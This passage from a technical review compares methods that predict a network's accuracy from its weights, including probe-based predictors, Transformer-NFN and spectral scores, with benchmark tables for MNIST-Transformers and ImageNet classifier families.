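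Any invertible matrix can mix the columns of an attention head's query matrix without changing the network's output, as long as its inverse undoes the mixing in the key matrix. The head's value and output matrices can be mixed in the same way. For a head with 16 numbers per query, the mixing matrix has 256 entries that can vary continuously, whereas ReLU neurons can only be reordered and rescaled. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* proves that, under mild conditions, these mixings and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of an attention step. The normalisation layers and ReLU perceptron in each block add other symmetries.

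This is a problem for layer statistics and spectral scores. A suitable mixing matrix can give a query matrix any spectrum of positive eigenvalues, flat or heavy-tailed, without changing any output. The paper's predictor, Transformer-NFN, therefore also uses the products of the query and key matrices and of the value and output matrices, which mixing leaves unchanged. Probes avoid the problem because they depend only on what the attention step computes.

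### Ranking vision transformers trained on MNIST

The layer statistics still predicted test accuracy on the main benchmark, MNIST-Transformers, after poor networks were removed. The benchmark contains transformers with two blocks and two attention heads per block, which differ in optimiser, learning rate, regularisation, initialisation and dropout. The table compares the statistics with other predictors at the same accuracy cutoffs.

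| Predictor | All | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% | Above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenProbe | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.904 | 0.900 | 0.898 |
| Transformer-NFN, best variant | 0.911 | 0.905 | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.892 |
| Transformer-NFN, original | 0.905 | 0.899 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.888 |
| ProbeGen | 0.898 | 0.878 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.851 |
| StatNN | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.860 | 0.856 |
| Plain perceptron | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.873 |

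Removing the poor networks lowers the scores of HiddenProbe and the Transformer-NFN variants by only about 0.02, so these methods do much more than detect failed runs. ProbeGen loses more and ends up slightly below StatNN. HiddenProbe's advantage over ProbeGen grows from 0.022 to 0.047, which suggests that the hidden layers help most with networks that work. For transformers, HiddenProbe uses 256 probes, made up of 64 images and 192 sequences of vectors that it feeds directly into the transformer blocks.

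The plain perceptron, which has no built-in symmetries, does unexpectedly well. It beats StatNN at every cutoff, and its τ does not fall as the cutoff rises. At the 80% cutoff, it puts 6.4% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5.4% for the best Transformer-NFN. Respecting the symmetries of attention therefore helps on this benchmark but is not essential.

Transformer-NFN predicts accuracy almost as well from the transformer blocks alone (τ = 0.902) as from all the weights. It gets a τ of 0.847 from only the final classification layer and 0.424 from only the embedding layer, which turns patches into vectors. In the Small CNN Zoo, by contrast, the final layer was nearly as informative as the whole network.

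All of these predictors learned from transformers of the same design. Accuracy prediction works within a zoo of vision transformers, as it does within a zoo of convolutional networks, but no one has used MNIST-Transformers to test whether predictors transfer to another kind of transformer.

### Where the spectral scores fail

The appendix of Wilson and colleagues shows that a weight-only score is not easier to carry over to a new architecture, even though it needs no fitting. The appendix gives Spearman correlations with accuracy, which should again be negative, for the ImageNet classifiers that they left out of their main result.

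| Networks | Free energy | Squared Frobenius norm | Squared spectral norm | Weighted α | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformers | −0.83 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| ViT transformers | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| All vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.31 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| EfficientNet | 0.54 | −0.83 | −0.84 | −0.81 | −0.95 |
| MNASNet | 0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
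| MobileNet | −1.00 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| VGG | 0.81 | −0.90 | −0.98 | −0.93 | 0.14 |
| All with dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.42 | −0.66 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

No score works for the vision transformers as a whole. The largest correlation, 0.77 for α, has the wrong sign, so the more accurate transformers tend to have lighter tails. The free energy does well among the Swin transformers, which compute attention within small windows of the image, but not among the ordinary ViTs. Judging by the values, there are only about six Swin transformers and five ViTs, and with five networks even a correlation of 0.9 could easily arise by chance.

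Wilson and colleagues suggest that splitting a vision transformer into features and a last layer may be too crude. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they make the same split in language models, where the free energy has correlations of −0.66 and −0.77 with benchmark accuracy. The number of features may also matter. A ViT-Base has 768 features for 1,000 classes, so it needs the modified formula, as ResNet-18 does. That formula does not directly allow comparisons between networks of different widths.

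The last layer probably contains the information needed to rank networks, since a predictor fitted to that layer alone ranked them well on MNIST-Transformers. That predictor could learn from thousands of similar networks which features of the weights matter, while the free energy is the same fixed formula for every network.

Wilson and colleagues write in their main text that the older scores do as poorly as the free energy on both vision transformers and networks with dropout, but their figures support this only for vision transformers. The correlation for weighted α has the right sign in all four dropout families, and it is −0.81 or stronger for EfficientNet and VGG. The correlation for the free energy has the wrong sign in three of the four, and the exception, MobileNet, seems to contain only three networks.

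Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents complex correlations in the last layer and may also invalidate the split into features and last-layer weights. Either effect would hurt the free energy most, because it uses only that layer. The older scores average over all layers, most of which are not next to the dropout step. But the pooled correlation for weighted α is only −0.45, so comparing different families remains unreliable.

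### Results by method and architecture

The table lists the main tests of each method on each kind of network. Values are τ unless stated otherwise, and a dash means that none of these studies ran such a test.

| Method | Multilayer perceptrons | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.91–0.94 for the same width and dataset; about 0.78 at double or half the width; about 0.60 on another dataset | 0.84–0.93 within a zoo; about 0.7 on another dataset; 0.72 on mixed architectures; 0.28–0.59 from tiny networks to ResNets | 0.88 within a zoo |
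| Predictors using all weights | DWSNet had the lowest error on 200 Fashion-MNIST perceptrons | 0.92–0.94 within most zoos; about 0.6–0.7 on another dataset; 0.80–0.87 on mixed architectures | 0.91 within a zoo |
| SNE | – | 0.86–0.94 within a zoo; about 0.71 on another dataset; 0.49–0.66 on a new architecture | 0.33–0.46 when fitted to convolutional networks |
| ProbeGen and HiddenProbe | – | 0.87–0.97 within a zoo; 0.93–0.94 on mixed architectures | 0.90–0.92 within a zoo |
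| Norms and weighted α | The norm gave no warning when an MNIST perceptron lost its accuracy | Often good within a family; sometimes the wrong sign after a change of training recipe | No consistent correlation; wrong sign for Swin |
| α | Fell below 2 in the collapsed MNIST perceptron; no relation to accuracy after layer replacement | Right direction at equal depth in the competition networks; wrong sign across ImageNet families without dropout | Spearman 0.77, the wrong sign |
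| Free energy | – | Spearman −0.71 without dropout, 0.00 with it | Spearman 0.14 |
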